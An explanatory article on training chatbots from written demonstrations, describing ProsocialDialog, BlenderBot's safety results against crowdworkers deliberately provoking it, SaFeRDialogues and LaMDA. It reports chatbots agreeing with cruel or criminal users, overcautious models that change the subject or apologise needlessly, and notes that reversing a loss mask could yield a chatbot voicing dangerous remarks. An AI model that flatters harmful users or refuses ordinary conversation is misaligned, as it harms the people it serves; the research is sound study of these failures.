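# Training dialogue models on human-written demonstration conversations: methods and limits

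## How a chatbot is trained on written conversations

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developers have trained further so that it answers people instead of continuing their text. One common way to do this is to collect conversations in which the chatbot replies as the developers want, and train the model to imitate those replies. Such a conversation, or a single reply, is called a *demonstration*, and the training is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). At first, people wrote most demonstrations by hand. Language models now write many of them, but the training step has hardly changed.

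### What a base model does

Developers start from a *base model*, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. A base model may not answer a question. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a likely piece of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

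To predict text well, a model has to predict what the people in it would say and do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a web forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals, writing styles and personalities. They show a short story generated by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. Next-token training rewards believable behavior whether or not it is decent, so a base model will continue a thread in the tone it already has, rude or kind.

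The text so far determines what kind of speaker a model writes as next, and a few labels can be enough. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes prompting base models with only the conversation so far and no instructions. The model continues as a Reddit poster after a thread title and some usernames, and it continues a chat after lines labeled "User" and "Assistant". The chat prompts end with the label "User", so the model writes the human's side.

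Developers can get a crude assistant from a base model without fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most probable continuation. Fine-tuning builds the same tendency into the model's parameters. Marks and colleagues say it refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate. Building on this view, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that if the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers' traits, its values come from whatever those speakers happened to write and may include some that nobody intended. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Anthropic's companion post, *persona selection model*, adds that longer fine-tuning, which became much more common in 2025, might make models less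 like the characters in their training text.

### One demonstration, from guidelines to text

In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected 58,137 conversations to teach chatbots how to respond when someone proposes something unethical or dangerous. One of these conversations, about a prank with a fire alarm, is a good example.

The researchers began with written descriptions of bad behavior. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, turned each description into a line of dialogue and drafted the next two lines, so people didn't have to invent nasty remarks. In our example, the first speaker wants to cause a panic by pulling the fire alarm. A *crowdworker*, someone paid by the task to do such writing online, then read the opening and picked or wrote a "rule of thumb", in this case that it's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire.

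Next came the reply itself. Kim and colleagues gave the crowdworkers five pieces of advice:

- Ground the reply in the rule of thumb.
- Suggest the better behavior kindly.
- Mention the better result it would bring.
- Make the other person want the change, rather than ordering it.
- Show empathy whenever possible.

The crowdworker wrote that a false alarm is a crime, disrupts people's lives and wastes the fire department's resources. GPT-3, still in the role of the prankster, generated a reply conceding that it all sounded like too much work. The researchers had asked for encouragement when the other speaker gives in, and the last reply expresses gladness, then adds that people who hear too many alarms might ignore a real one.

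Not every line follows the advice. The opening draft was meant to contain a sympathetic question, but the published dialogue instead has a flat rebuke telling the prankster to stop thinking about it. SFT will also make the model more likely to produce that rebuke.

Other crowdworkers proofread the conversations, and three more checked each one for incoherent or harsh lines. If even one of the three flagged a problem, the conversation went back for rewriting. This happened to 13.9% of conversations after the first check and 3.5% after the second. In all, 212 people took part, earning about $15 an hour on average. Of those who answered a survey, 73% were white and 62% leaned liberal, and Kim and colleagues warn that the rules of thumb reflect this group and mainly US culture.

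The conversation now has to become a single string of text. Training software typically stores it as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a *chat template* joins them with special tokens that mark who is speaking. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used one such format for the Tülu models in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, which came out after Kim and colleagues' work. In that format, the fire-alarm dialogue would begin with a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the prankster's line, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the reply, and an end-of-text marker. The remaining turns would follow the same pattern. Many templates add a system role for standing instructions, such as the RLHF Book's example instruction to talk like a pirate.

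When someone later uses the chatbot, the software adds their message in the same format and starts an empty assistant turn. The model fills in the turn and stops at the end marker. The model is still continuing a document, as the base model did, but the document now always has the same layout.

### The loss, and which tokens count

SFT adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For a reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

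$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{all preceding text}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the token that really comes next, and log is the natural logarithm. The preceding text includes the user's messages and the earlier tokens of the reply.

Suppose the crowdworker had written "Leave it alone", and that each word is one token. The model gives "Leave" a probability of 0.5, then "it" 0.8, then "alone" 0.9. The negative logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 1.02. The model would produce the whole reply with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and −log 0.36 is also 1.02. Most of the loss comes from the first word, which had the lowest probability. If a training step raises that probability to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss drops to 0.84.

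This formula scores each token given the words the person wrote before it, but a deployed model has to continue from its own words, where small errors can accumulate. The formula also has no term for any other reply, so training that makes the good reply more probable can do the same for a bad reply that resembles it.

Training on conversations uses the same loss as pretraining, but usually counts only some of the tokens. Wang and colleagues multiply each token's term in the loss by 1 if the token belongs to the assistant and by 0 if it doesn't, which is called *loss masking*. The user's words still affect the probabilities because they are part of the preceding text, but the model isn't trained to produce them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for masking prompts: training on them wastes some of the learning signal, and it can lead the model to memorize them.

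The fire-alarm dialogue needs a mask for a more basic reason, which is that the mask determines which of the two speakers the model learns to play. Kim and colleagues trained their chatbot, Prost, only on the guiding speaker's turns. They warn that someone could instead use the other speaker's lines as targets and get a chatbot that produces disturbing or dangerous remarks. This would only require reversing the mask on the same file.

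Developers handle the details differently. If a conversation has three assistant turns, a developer can count all three in one pass or split the conversation into three examples that each count only the last turn. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes masking the control tokens as well as the user's instructions. Masking is also optional. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used open-source tool, developers must turn on a setting to train only on the assistant's messages in conversational data.

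The RLHF Book includes an exercise that fine-tunes a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on No Robots, a set of written examples. Before fine-tuning, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the speaker markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers and then stops.

### What people contribute

Crowdworkers and other contributors can supply this data in several ways, only some of which give the training set bad replies that are labeled as bad.

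One person can write the entire conversation. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had trainers play both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. Or a person can play only the assistant while someone else plays the user. The nonprofit LAION's *Guidelines*, written for volunteers building an open dataset, set separate rules for each role. Volunteers playing the assistant should stay polite even to a rude user and ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Those playing the user should vary their phrasing and politeness. A model can also play the user, as GPT-3 did in ProsocialDialog. Instead of writing conversations, people can answer single prompts, as the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor.

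All three produce only *positive examples*, meaning replies for the model to imitate. Bad text can still appear in the conversation, as the prankster's lines do. For *SaFeRDialogues* (2021), crowdworkers wrote responses to 7,049 snippets of dialogue that each ended in an unsafe message, sometimes from a chatbot. A model trained on this data is given the unsafe messages as context, but it is trained to imitate only the crowdworkers' responses.

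When a crowdworker rewrites a model's draft, the new version is a positive example. If the developers keep the draft, it can serve as a *negative example*, a reply the model should not give. In ProsocialDialog, proofreaders changed 1.1 lines per dialogue in the first round and 1.7 in the second, and the training used the corrected versions.

Rating replies directly provides examples of both good and bad ones. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes how crowdworkers for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset tried to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive, while annotators labeled each chatbot line for safety. The annotators marked 40% of the roughly 79,000 utterances as offensive. People can also rank replies against each other. LAION asks its volunteers to rank a reply that admits ignorance below a correct answer and above a wrong one, an ordering that a single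 demonstration cannot show.

Models now write much of the demonstration data. The RLHF Book reports that the best human-written datasets soon after ChatGPT's release had as few as 10,000 examples, and that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes the instructions given to one model that writes such data, which are much like LAION's advice to people: vary the topic, framing and length, avoid near-copies, and make each prompt sound like a message a real person would send. Most synthetic data still consists of good replies to imitate, so it still has the limits of positive examples.

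### Instruction tuning, preference pairs and RLHF

*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on many tasks, such as translating a sentence, summarizing an article, or judging whether a review is favorable. Each task is stated in words and paired with a correct answer. Researchers can build such data cheaply by adding instructions to existing language-processing datasets. Instruction tuning commonly uses the same loss as training on conversations, but the replies look different. Among the datasets Wang and colleagues compared, answers in Open Assistant, which people wrote from scratch, were on average nearly seven times as long as those in Flan V2, a collection of tasks converted from existing datasets.

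A *preference pair* consists of two replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ranking four replies from best to worst gives six pairs. The chosen reply only has to be better than the rejected one, so people can supply pairs for questions they would struggle to answer well themselves. A pair also includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration does not.

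*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses such comparisons indirectly. The RLHF Book traces the method to problems where people can recognize a good result more easily than they can define one. Ouyang and colleagues first trained a separate reward model to predict which reply people would prefer. The chatbot then wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the chatbot so that its replies would score higher. RLHF thus gives the model a score for a reply it wrote itself, while SFT gives it a target for every token of somebody else's reply.

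### What good replies alone might teach

Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give a certain reply, and they predict that training on the reply makes the Assistant more like that character in general. In their best-known evidence, models trained on insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. Training on good replies alone might likewise improve a model's behavior broadly, but the insecure-code result doesn't establish this.

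Demonstrations are limited to what people thought to write or were allowed to write. LAION, for example, tells volunteers not to send requests that the assistant could only refuse. This rule is a sensible way to get useful conversations, but it leaves the model with few refusals to imitate.

Prost provides early, partial evidence that what a chatbot learns from positive examples can carry over to new insults. Kim and colleagues tested it on toxic remarks from Reddit that were not in its training data. It agreed with 7.3% of them, or 4.6% when it wrote out a rule of thumb before replying, compared with 18.6% for GPT-3. The comparison is loose because the underlying models differ. Kim and colleagues also warn that a chatbot trained on their dataset alone might turn negative about everything, so they mixed in six sets of friendlier conversations.

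## BlenderBot: polite training conversations and hostile users

In 2020 Facebook released BlenderBot, a chatbot for friendly conversation on any subject. Its base model had learned from about 1.5 billion examples to write the next comment in a Reddit thread. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) explain that this wasn't enough because Reddit threads are group discussions, while a chatbot talks to one person, and because the threads stay noisy even after filtering. So they fine-tuned the model on four much smaller sets of conversations that crowdworkers had written under instructions not to use toxic language.

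A Facebook team that included some of the same researchers then measured how the model behaved with people trying to provoke it. Together, the two sets of results make BlenderBot a useful early test of what a model learns from polite demonstrations.

### How crowdworkers wrote the four sets

The first set, ConvAI2, is small talk between strangers. It extends PersonaChat, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) describe in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. One group of crowdworkers invented 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian." The researchers paired other crowdworkers at random, gave each a character that the partner couldn't see, and asked them to chat naturally and get to know each other. In an early trial people talked about their own character too much, so the researchers added an instruction to both ask and answer questions. A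 message could have at most 15 words, and the software returned an error if someone copied a line from the character description. PersonaChat has 10,907 conversations and 162,064 utterances, or single messages. The ConvAI2 training data has about 140,000 utterances.

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 crowdworkers in the United States to write the conversations in Empathetic Dialogues, which they describe in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. Each worker chose an emotion from a list of 32, such as "proud" or "afraid", and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. Pairs of workers then had two short chats, taking turns as the speaker, who told their story, and the listener. The listener saw neither the emotion nor the written description and had to infer the feeling from the chat. In one example, the speaker has been hearing strange noises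 around the house at night, and the listener says that's scary and asks what the noises might be.

People didn't choose all the emotions equally often, so after the first rounds the researchers offered new workers only the three chosen least. They collected 24,850 conversations averaging 4.31 utterances each, or about 107,000 utterances in total. Roller and colleagues give the size as 50,000 utterances, perhaps because they count only the listener's.

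The third set, *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), teaches a chatbot to talk about facts. In each conversation, one worker played a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". Before each of the wizard's turns, the software searched Wikipedia and showed the wizard passages that the apprentice couldn't see. The wizard chose a sentence to use, or chose none, and then wrote a reply. The researchers told wizards not to parrot Wikipedia and to make the facts fun. The set has 22,311 conversations and 201,999 utterances on 1,365 topics, including commuting and Gouda cheese.

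A model could learn all three skills and still be bad at switching between them in one conversation. Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Put it All Together*, collected Blended Skill Talk to deal with this. They asked workers to show knowledge or empathy, or to talk about their character, whenever it suited the conversation. One worker in each pair saw three suggested replies before every turn, one from a model trained on each of the older sets. The worker could use, edit or ignore these, and used a suggestion in 20.5% of utterances. The set has about 6,800 conversations and 76,000 utterances.

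Smith and colleagues also removed low-quality conversations, in which either person wrote very short messages, typed too much in capitals, or wrote something flagged by a safety classifier (a model that labels text as safe or unsafe). This kept abuse out of the replies that BlenderBot would imitate, but also out of the messages those replies answered, so the dataset has almost no examples of someone responding to an insult.

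### Training on all four together

Roller and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot on the four sets jointly, with the ordinary SFT loss. Smith and colleagues had found that mixing sets like this can go wrong. ConvAI2 conversations begin with a character description and Wizard of Wikipedia conversations begin with a topic, so a model can learn to respond to a character description with small talk and to a topic with facts, while making little use of what the other person says.

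They measured this with models that choose their replies from the training conversations, so they could count how many replies came from each dataset. On Blended Skill Talk, where every speaker has a character, a model trained on the three older sets took 64.4% of its replies from ConvAI2 and 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. The researchers then added characters and topics to the training conversations that lacked them, and the shares changed to 38.9% from ConvAI2 and 29.4% from Wizard of Wikipedia.

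With this fix, training on the mixture worked well. People who chatted with the models rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like a long conversation with each. Models trained on a single older dataset scored between 2.6 and 3.0. A model trained on all three older datasets and then on Blended Skill Talk scored 3.6.

Roller and colleagues showed people pairs of transcripts and asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. The version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters beat Meena, a Google chatbot, 75% to 25%, and nearly tied with human speakers, 49% to 51%. Roller and colleagues warn against reading much into the near-tie because the chats were short, started with "Hi!" and rarely got past shallow topics.

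BlenderBot also often agreed with people. If someone mentioned having a dog, it tended to reply that it had one too and loved walking it. This is pleasant enough in small talk, but it's a problem when the other person says something cruel.

### Ordinary chat and hostile chat

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared the 2.7-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning on the four sets. Each version replied to 2,000 openings of ordinary conversations from ConvAI2, and a safety classifier checked the replies. It flagged 8.1% of them before fine-tuning and 1.8% after, compared with 3.9% of the human replies in ConvAI2. On 2,000 openings from Reddit, which contain more offensive material, the rate fell from 19.3% to 10.0%.

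The hostile conversations came from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots. At first, many workers swore at the chatbot. After new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages, but the chatbots gave more unsafe replies. Xu and colleagues held back 180 of these dialogues for testing. Each model wrote the next reply in each dialogue, and three people judged whether it was acceptable.

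BlenderBot's replies were acceptable 55.0% of the time. The Reddit-only model, with no polite fine-tuning at all, managed 57.2%.

The gap amounts to four replies out of 180, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuning did harm. The test was also somewhat unfair to BlenderBot, because crowdworkers had produced the dialogues by probing six BlenderBot-based systems for weaknesses, but not the Reddit-only model. BlenderBot gave slightly fewer of the worst replies, which the judges thought most people would find unsafe (12.2% against 15.0%). The test does show that a large improvement in ordinary chat came with no measurable improvement under attack.

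Xu and colleagues found much the same with another way of making a model polite. They labeled training examples by style so that users could later request a style such as "calm". In a smaller model, requesting "calm" cut flagged replies to Reddit openings from 16.1% to 3.8%. On the hostile dialogues, the calm setting scored 60.0%, slightly below the 62.2% for the same kind of model with no style requested.

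### Why the model does not learn to answer abuse

If no message in the training set is abusive, the SFT loss has no term for how the model responds to abuse. The model's response to an abusive message then depends on what it learned from other text.

Xu and colleagues note that their models often repeat parts of the user's message, including offensive words. Roller and colleagues had already warned that filtering the training data wouldn't solve this, since a user can supply the unsafe text. Training on friendly conversations reinforces a second habit, agreeing with the user. The models also retain what they learned from Reddit, where people often answer an insult with another one.

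BlenderBot's failures seem to come from these habits. When a user said they made fun of old people for being gross, BlenderBot agreed that old people are gross and added that it likes to play with its dogs in the park. When another user described going to the park to steal people's things, BlenderBot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun," and asked about pets. Both replies have the cheerful tone of ConvAI2, and the second would be fine if the user had described a picnic.

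Crowdworkers' conversations with the chatbots fit this explanation. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of safe ones. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much copying, agreement and Reddit each contribute, but all three would leave a model vulnerable to hostile users if its demonstration conversations were all polite.

### Deleting unsafe examples or replacing the reply

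To keep models from picking up abuse from Reddit, Xu and colleagues tried to filter it out of the data before training 400-million-parameter models from scratch. In one version, they deleted every example where the classifier flagged the reply or the message before it, leaving 70% of the data. In another, they deleted everything by any author with more than 12% of posts flagged, leaving 30%.

Without any deletion, the classifier flagged 15.9% of replies to Reddit openings. Deleting authors reduced this to 11.1%, and deleting examples reduced it to 5.8%. Deleting authors removed more text and helped less, probably because many people who are usually inoffensive sometimes write something toxic.

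Deletion removes the hostile messages along with the bad replies, so the model gets no practice at responding to such messages. Xu and colleagues' alternative, "baked-in" safety, keeps the hostile message and swaps in a safe reply. In one example, someone says they hate everyone, and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The new reply offers to talk about something else and suggests Party City, a chain of party-supply stores. The researchers drew the suggested topics at random from a list of 1,087 that they judged safe. The training itself doesn't change, because the new reply is just another positive example.

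For the pretrained 400-million-parameter model, Xu and colleagues replaced the reply in half of the flagged examples and discarded the other half. The classifier then flagged only 0.05% of the model's replies, but the model had become over-cautious and kept changing the subject when nothing was wrong. Its word overlap with the human replies in ConvAI2, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.072, compared with 0.153 for the model with no safety training.

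They then fine-tuned this cautious model on the four polite sets, and the share of its replies that were flagged rose from 0.05% to 13.2%. The model trained with unsafe examples deleted reached only 6.8% after the same fine-tuning. The polite sets contain almost no abuse and no abrupt changes of subject in response to it, so fine-tuning on them probably made the model lose the habit of changing the subject. Developers who add polite conversations at the end of training may therefore undo safety behavior they taught earlier.

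Xu and colleagues fixed this by also including changes of subject in the fine-tuning mixture. With enough of them, flagged replies fell to 0.2%, and the overlap with human replies was 0.186, about the same as for the models trained on filtered data.

On these figures, replacing replies works better than deleting them, but the comparison relies on a classifier, and Xu and colleagues didn't run the deletion models on the 180 hostile dialogues. The closest test is of DialoGPT, another chatbot trained on Reddit, whose developers had removed offensive forums from its data. It gave acceptable replies 52.8% of the time, or 61.7% when the researchers forced it to write longer ones. Chance could explain any difference between the first figure and BlenderBot's, and the second is only modestly better than BlenderBot's. DialoGPT also differs from BlenderBot in other ways.

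### Safety inside the model or beside it

Xu and colleagues tested baked-in safety on the hostile dialogues, using the 2.7-billion-parameter model. They also tested BlenderBot with a separate safety classifier that checks both the user's message and BlenderBot's draft reply. If the classifier flags either one, the software changes the subject instead of sending the draft.

| System | Acceptable replies to 180 hostile dialogues |
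|---|---|
| Reddit-only model | 57.2% |
| BlenderBot | 55.0% |
| Baked-in safety from the start of pretraining | 68.3% |
| Baked-in safety added during fine-tuning | 75.6% |
| BlenderBot with a separate safety classifier | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with a classifier trained on adversarial chats | 94.4% |

Replacing the replies raised BlenderBot's score by about 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model can learn to handle hostile messages from positive examples if those examples include hostile messages.

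But the baked-in model didn't learn everything it could have from its training data. The researchers had used the same classifier to choose which replies to replace, and that classifier scored 87.2% when it ran alongside BlenderBot, about twelve points higher than the baked-in model.

The models may have partly learned to avoid text that looks like Reddit, which is often hostile, instead of learning to recognize hostility. The model changed the subject in response to 66.1% of Reddit openings, and the version with baked-in safety from the start did so for 97.2%, although the classifier had found something unsafe in only about 30% of the Reddit training examples. Neither version ever changed the subject this way in ordinary chats with people. Avoiding Reddit-like text rather than hostility would also explain why the version with baked-in safety from the start still did worse on the hostile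 dialogues.

The 94.4% result comes from a classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, including chatbot replies labeled as bad. This gave it an advantage, since the test used different dialogues of the same kind. It also interrupted ordinary chat less often, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies compared with 2.6% for the other classifier. BlenderBot's own SFT loss could not use the bad replies, whereas later methods such as CRINGE and ORPO use negative examples when training the chatbot.

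Despite these scores, Xu and colleagues argue for building safety into the model itself, mainly for practical reasons. Facebook released BlenderBot openly, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate classifier. Running two models also takes more computing power.

The classifier wasn't perfect either. When a user asked BlenderBot whether it had a least favorite country, it answered that it lived in the U.S. and hated it there. The best classifier let this through, perhaps because neither the question nor the answer contains an offensive word.

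A deeper problem with these scores is that any inoffensive reply counts as a success. Offering to discuss Party City counts, but it doesn't tell the user what was wrong. Kim and colleagues add that stock evasions disrupt conversations and can block harmless discussion of subjects such as race or gender, which shuts out the people who most want to discuss them. To respond better, a chatbot needs demonstrations of what to say.

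### Written answers to difficult turns

*SaFeRDialogues* provides such demonstrations for one situation, in which someone tells the chatbot that it has said something offensive. BlenderBot handled this badly. In one test, when a user objected to an attack, it replied that it wasn't attacking anyone and then called the user a loser.

*SaFeRDialogues* took the unsafe messages from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations. One group of crowdworkers wrote an objection to each message. Another group answered the objection, with instructions to be polite, acknowledge the feedback, avoid arguing and steer the conversation somewhere friendlier. Three people then judged whether each answer would lead to a more civil conversation. *SaFeRDialogues* kept the 7,881 answers, out of 11,246, that at least two of the three approved.

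They expected a model trained only on these answers to apologize far too much, so they mixed them in equal proportion with Blended Skill Talk. They never tested this expectation by training a model on the apologies alone. One version of the mixture kept the character descriptions in Blended Skill Talk. The apology conversations had none, and the model apparently learned to treat a missing description as a cue to apologize. In general conversation, 25% of its replies contained "sorry", and only 40% of those suited the context. Smith and colleagues had found the same kind of shortcut, and the fix was again to make the sets look alike. With the descriptions removed, 6.1% of replies in general conversation contained "sorry", compared with 4.7% for the original BlenderBot.

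The fine-tuned model apologized in about 90% of its responses to objections, up from 19.2%. People chose its replies over the original BlenderBot's by 83% to 17% when asked which would lead to a more civil conversation. They also found it about as engaging as the original in ordinary chat.

The model didn't learn much variety, though. Five apologies made up over 80% of its responses to objections. It also struggled to tell who an objection was aimed at. In one conversation, the model mentioned that women couldn't vote until 1920, the user called this sexist, and the model apologized as though it had made a sexist remark. In another, a user said that a hairdresser had called their hair ugly. The model responded sensibly when the other speaker called this an awful thing "that she said to you", but apologized when the wording was "to say to another person". Larger chatbots later developed a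 related problem, over-refusal.

This model can also apologize for a remark, promise to reflect on it, and make the same remark in the next conversation, because the exchange doesn't update its parameters. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the work as a limited first step.

ProsocialDialog covers the opposite situation, where the user proposes something harmful. Kim and colleagues point out that BlenderBot and the language models GPT-3 and OPT all condoned a user's remark about seeing someone overdose and not telling anyone. They attribute such responses to training data that is mostly positive or agreeable. To check this, they ran a sentiment classifier over several existing dialogue sets and found few negative utterances. Their own set has far more, because its crowdworkers had to disagree with the other speaker. It contains 331,362 utterances, more than any of the four sets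 used to train BlenderBot.

To help a chatbot learn when to object and when not to, three annotators labeled GPT-3's side of each conversation as casual, as needing caution, or as needing human intervention, for example in a medical emergency. The labels describe what the chatbot should do next, so a conversation doesn't count as unsafe merely because it mentions a minority group. In some conversations, the label changes from caution back to casual after the other speaker accepts the criticism, which gives a model examples of when to stop objecting.

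Kim and colleagues used these labels to train a separate model called Canary. Given a conversation, it outputs a label and, where needed, a rule the chatbot can base its reply on, such as "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." Xu and colleagues' classifiers are also separate from the chatbot, but they lead it to change the subject, while Canary gives it a reason to use in its reply. When social norms change, developers can update Canary without retraining the chatbot.

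In some situations, no reply that a crowdworker could write would be enough. Kim and colleagues told annotators that a chatbot's response can't resolve a case that needs human intervention. In their data, no such conversation returns to being casual.

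## LaMDA: crowdworkers' ratings and corrections in one model

Facebook's researchers could use bad replies to train a separate classifier, but BlenderBot itself learned only from good ones. Google's chatbot LaMDA used one model both to draft several replies and to judge them, then sent the user the best one. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model was trained on crowdworkers' ratings of its replies and on corrections by crowdworkers who looked up its factual claims.

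LaMDA has three sizes, with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. It was pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of text, half of which was dialogue from public forums. The human-annotated data was less than 0.001% of the size of the pretraining text.

### Three sets of conversations

For the quality set, crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA about any topic, in 6,400 dialogues of 14 to 30 turns. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a reply received a label if at least three of them agreed. A reply that wasn't sensible was automatically marked as neither specific nor interesting, and one that wasn't specific couldn't count as interesting. A dull chatbot can score well on sensibleness alone. In earlier research, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70%. "Me too" is a sensible response to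 "I love Eurovision", but it isn't specific, because it would fit hundreds of other remarks.

Thoppilan and colleagues give the size of this set as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The smaller number probably counts only LaMDA's replies, since it is about half the larger one. If it counted all turns, the dialogues would average fewer than ten turns each, which is below the required minimum.

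The safety set has 8,000 dialogues and 48,000 turns. Crowdworkers and Google employees held three kinds of conversation with LaMDA:

- In natural conversations, they could talk about anything.
- In sensitive ones, they opened with a topic they considered controversial or uncomfortable.
- In adversarial ones, they tried to provoke an unsafe reply at every turn.

Three crowdworkers checked each reply against Google's safety rules, which cover slurs, violence, conspiracy theories, and medical and financial advice. A reply counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of the three found no violation. About 6,500 replies, or 14%, failed.

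Other people might have labeled the conversations differently. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected new safety ratings for 350 of the adversarial conversations from 104 crowdworkers and a safety expert. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them, nearly always because the expert saw a problem that the majority didn't. The rate for the whole set may differ, because the researchers picked equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. Still, LaMDA may have learned to accept some replies that a specialist would reject.

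The third set has 4,000 dialogues with 40,000 turns. Crowdworkers steered the conversations toward factual questions, looked up LaMDA's claims and rewrote its replies. For another 1,000 dialogues, they labeled whether the lookups and rewrites were correct.

### Writing and judging in one text format

LaMDA can only predict text, so Thoppilan and colleagues wrote the ratings as text too. For example, a user might say "What's up?" and get the reply "not much." The researchers trained the model to write this reply by putting the word RESPONSE between the two messages and computing the loss only on the reply, much like the masking used in ordinary SFT. They trained it to judge the reply by adding the name of a quality and a rating after it, and computing the loss only on the rating.

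| Training text | Part counted in the loss | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| What's up? RESPONSE not much. | not much. | The reply |
| What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1 | 1 | That the reply makes sense |
| What's up? RESPONSE not much. INTERESTING 0 | 0 | That the reply is not interesting |
| What's up? RESPONSE not much. UNSAFE 0 | 0 | That the reply is not unsafe |

The loss for a judging example is

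$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{rating} \mid \text{conversation, reply, name of the quality}).$$

The reply is part of the preceding text, so its tokens add nothing to the loss, and bad replies can therefore be used in training. If the reply were an insult followed by "UNSAFE 1", training would make the 1 more probable after that insult, but it wouldn't train the model to write the insult. The same parameters are used to write and rate replies, though, so learning to rate might also change how the model writes. The published results don't isolate this effect.

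### Choosing a reply

When a user sends a message, LaMDA drafts several replies. The software appends the name of a quality to each draft and reads the probability that the model assigns to the desired rating. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the draft, whereas a separate classifier like BlenderBot's has to process both again.

The software first discards any draft whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It then ranks the rest by

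$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

An example with made-up probabilities shows the effect of giving "sensible" a weight of three. A witty but confusing draft gets 0.5 for sensible, 0.9 for specific and 0.9 for interesting, while a plainer one gets 0.85, 0.9 and 0.5. The witty draft would score higher with equal weights, 2.30 to 2.25, but the plainer one scores higher with LaMDA's weights, 3.95 to 3.30.

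### Where the generator's good replies came from

Thoppilan and colleagues used the unsafe replies only to train LaMDA as a discriminator, which judges replies. To train it as a generator, which writes them, they sampled 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, scored them with the discriminators, and kept 800,000 that rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting. They then fine-tuned the model to produce those replies. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) write in a Google blog post that this was meant to increase the proportion of good drafts.

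The people who wrote these turns were chatting with each other online, not trying to teach a chatbot. A discriminator trained on crowdworkers' ratings selected the turns to use as demonstrations. Labels on roughly 110,000 replies were enough to produce 800,000 demonstrations. But if the raters overlooked some kind of bad reply, the discriminator could miss it too, both when selecting training data and when LaMDA talks to a user.

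### Looking up a claim and rewriting the reply

The generator also learned from replies that crowdworkers had corrected. A worker read a statement by LaMDA and decided whether it needed checking. Common knowledge didn't, and neither did claims about LaMDA's invented persona, such as "I baked three cakes last week." If a claim needed checking, the worker typed queries into a toolset with a search system, a calculator and a translator. The worker could then rewrite the statement to match the results, adding a link if the information came from the open web.

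Each correction provides examples of two tasks. In one, the input is the conversation and LaMDA's draft, and the target is a search query. In the other, the input also includes the query and its result, and the target is either another query or the rewritten reply. If the draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search result gives it as 35, the target reply uses 35. Each target begins with a word that marks it for the toolset or the user, so the first word of the trained model's output determines where the software sends it.

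Thoppilan and colleagues show the trained model at work in a chat where one of them asked what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures:

1. LaMDA's draft praised the sculptures and added that Gascoigne had helped inspire the painter Miró. This is implausible, since Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s.
2. LaMDA searched for "Miró and Gascoigne". The top result, from an art gallery's website, called the course of her artistic life an inspiration to people who find their calling late.
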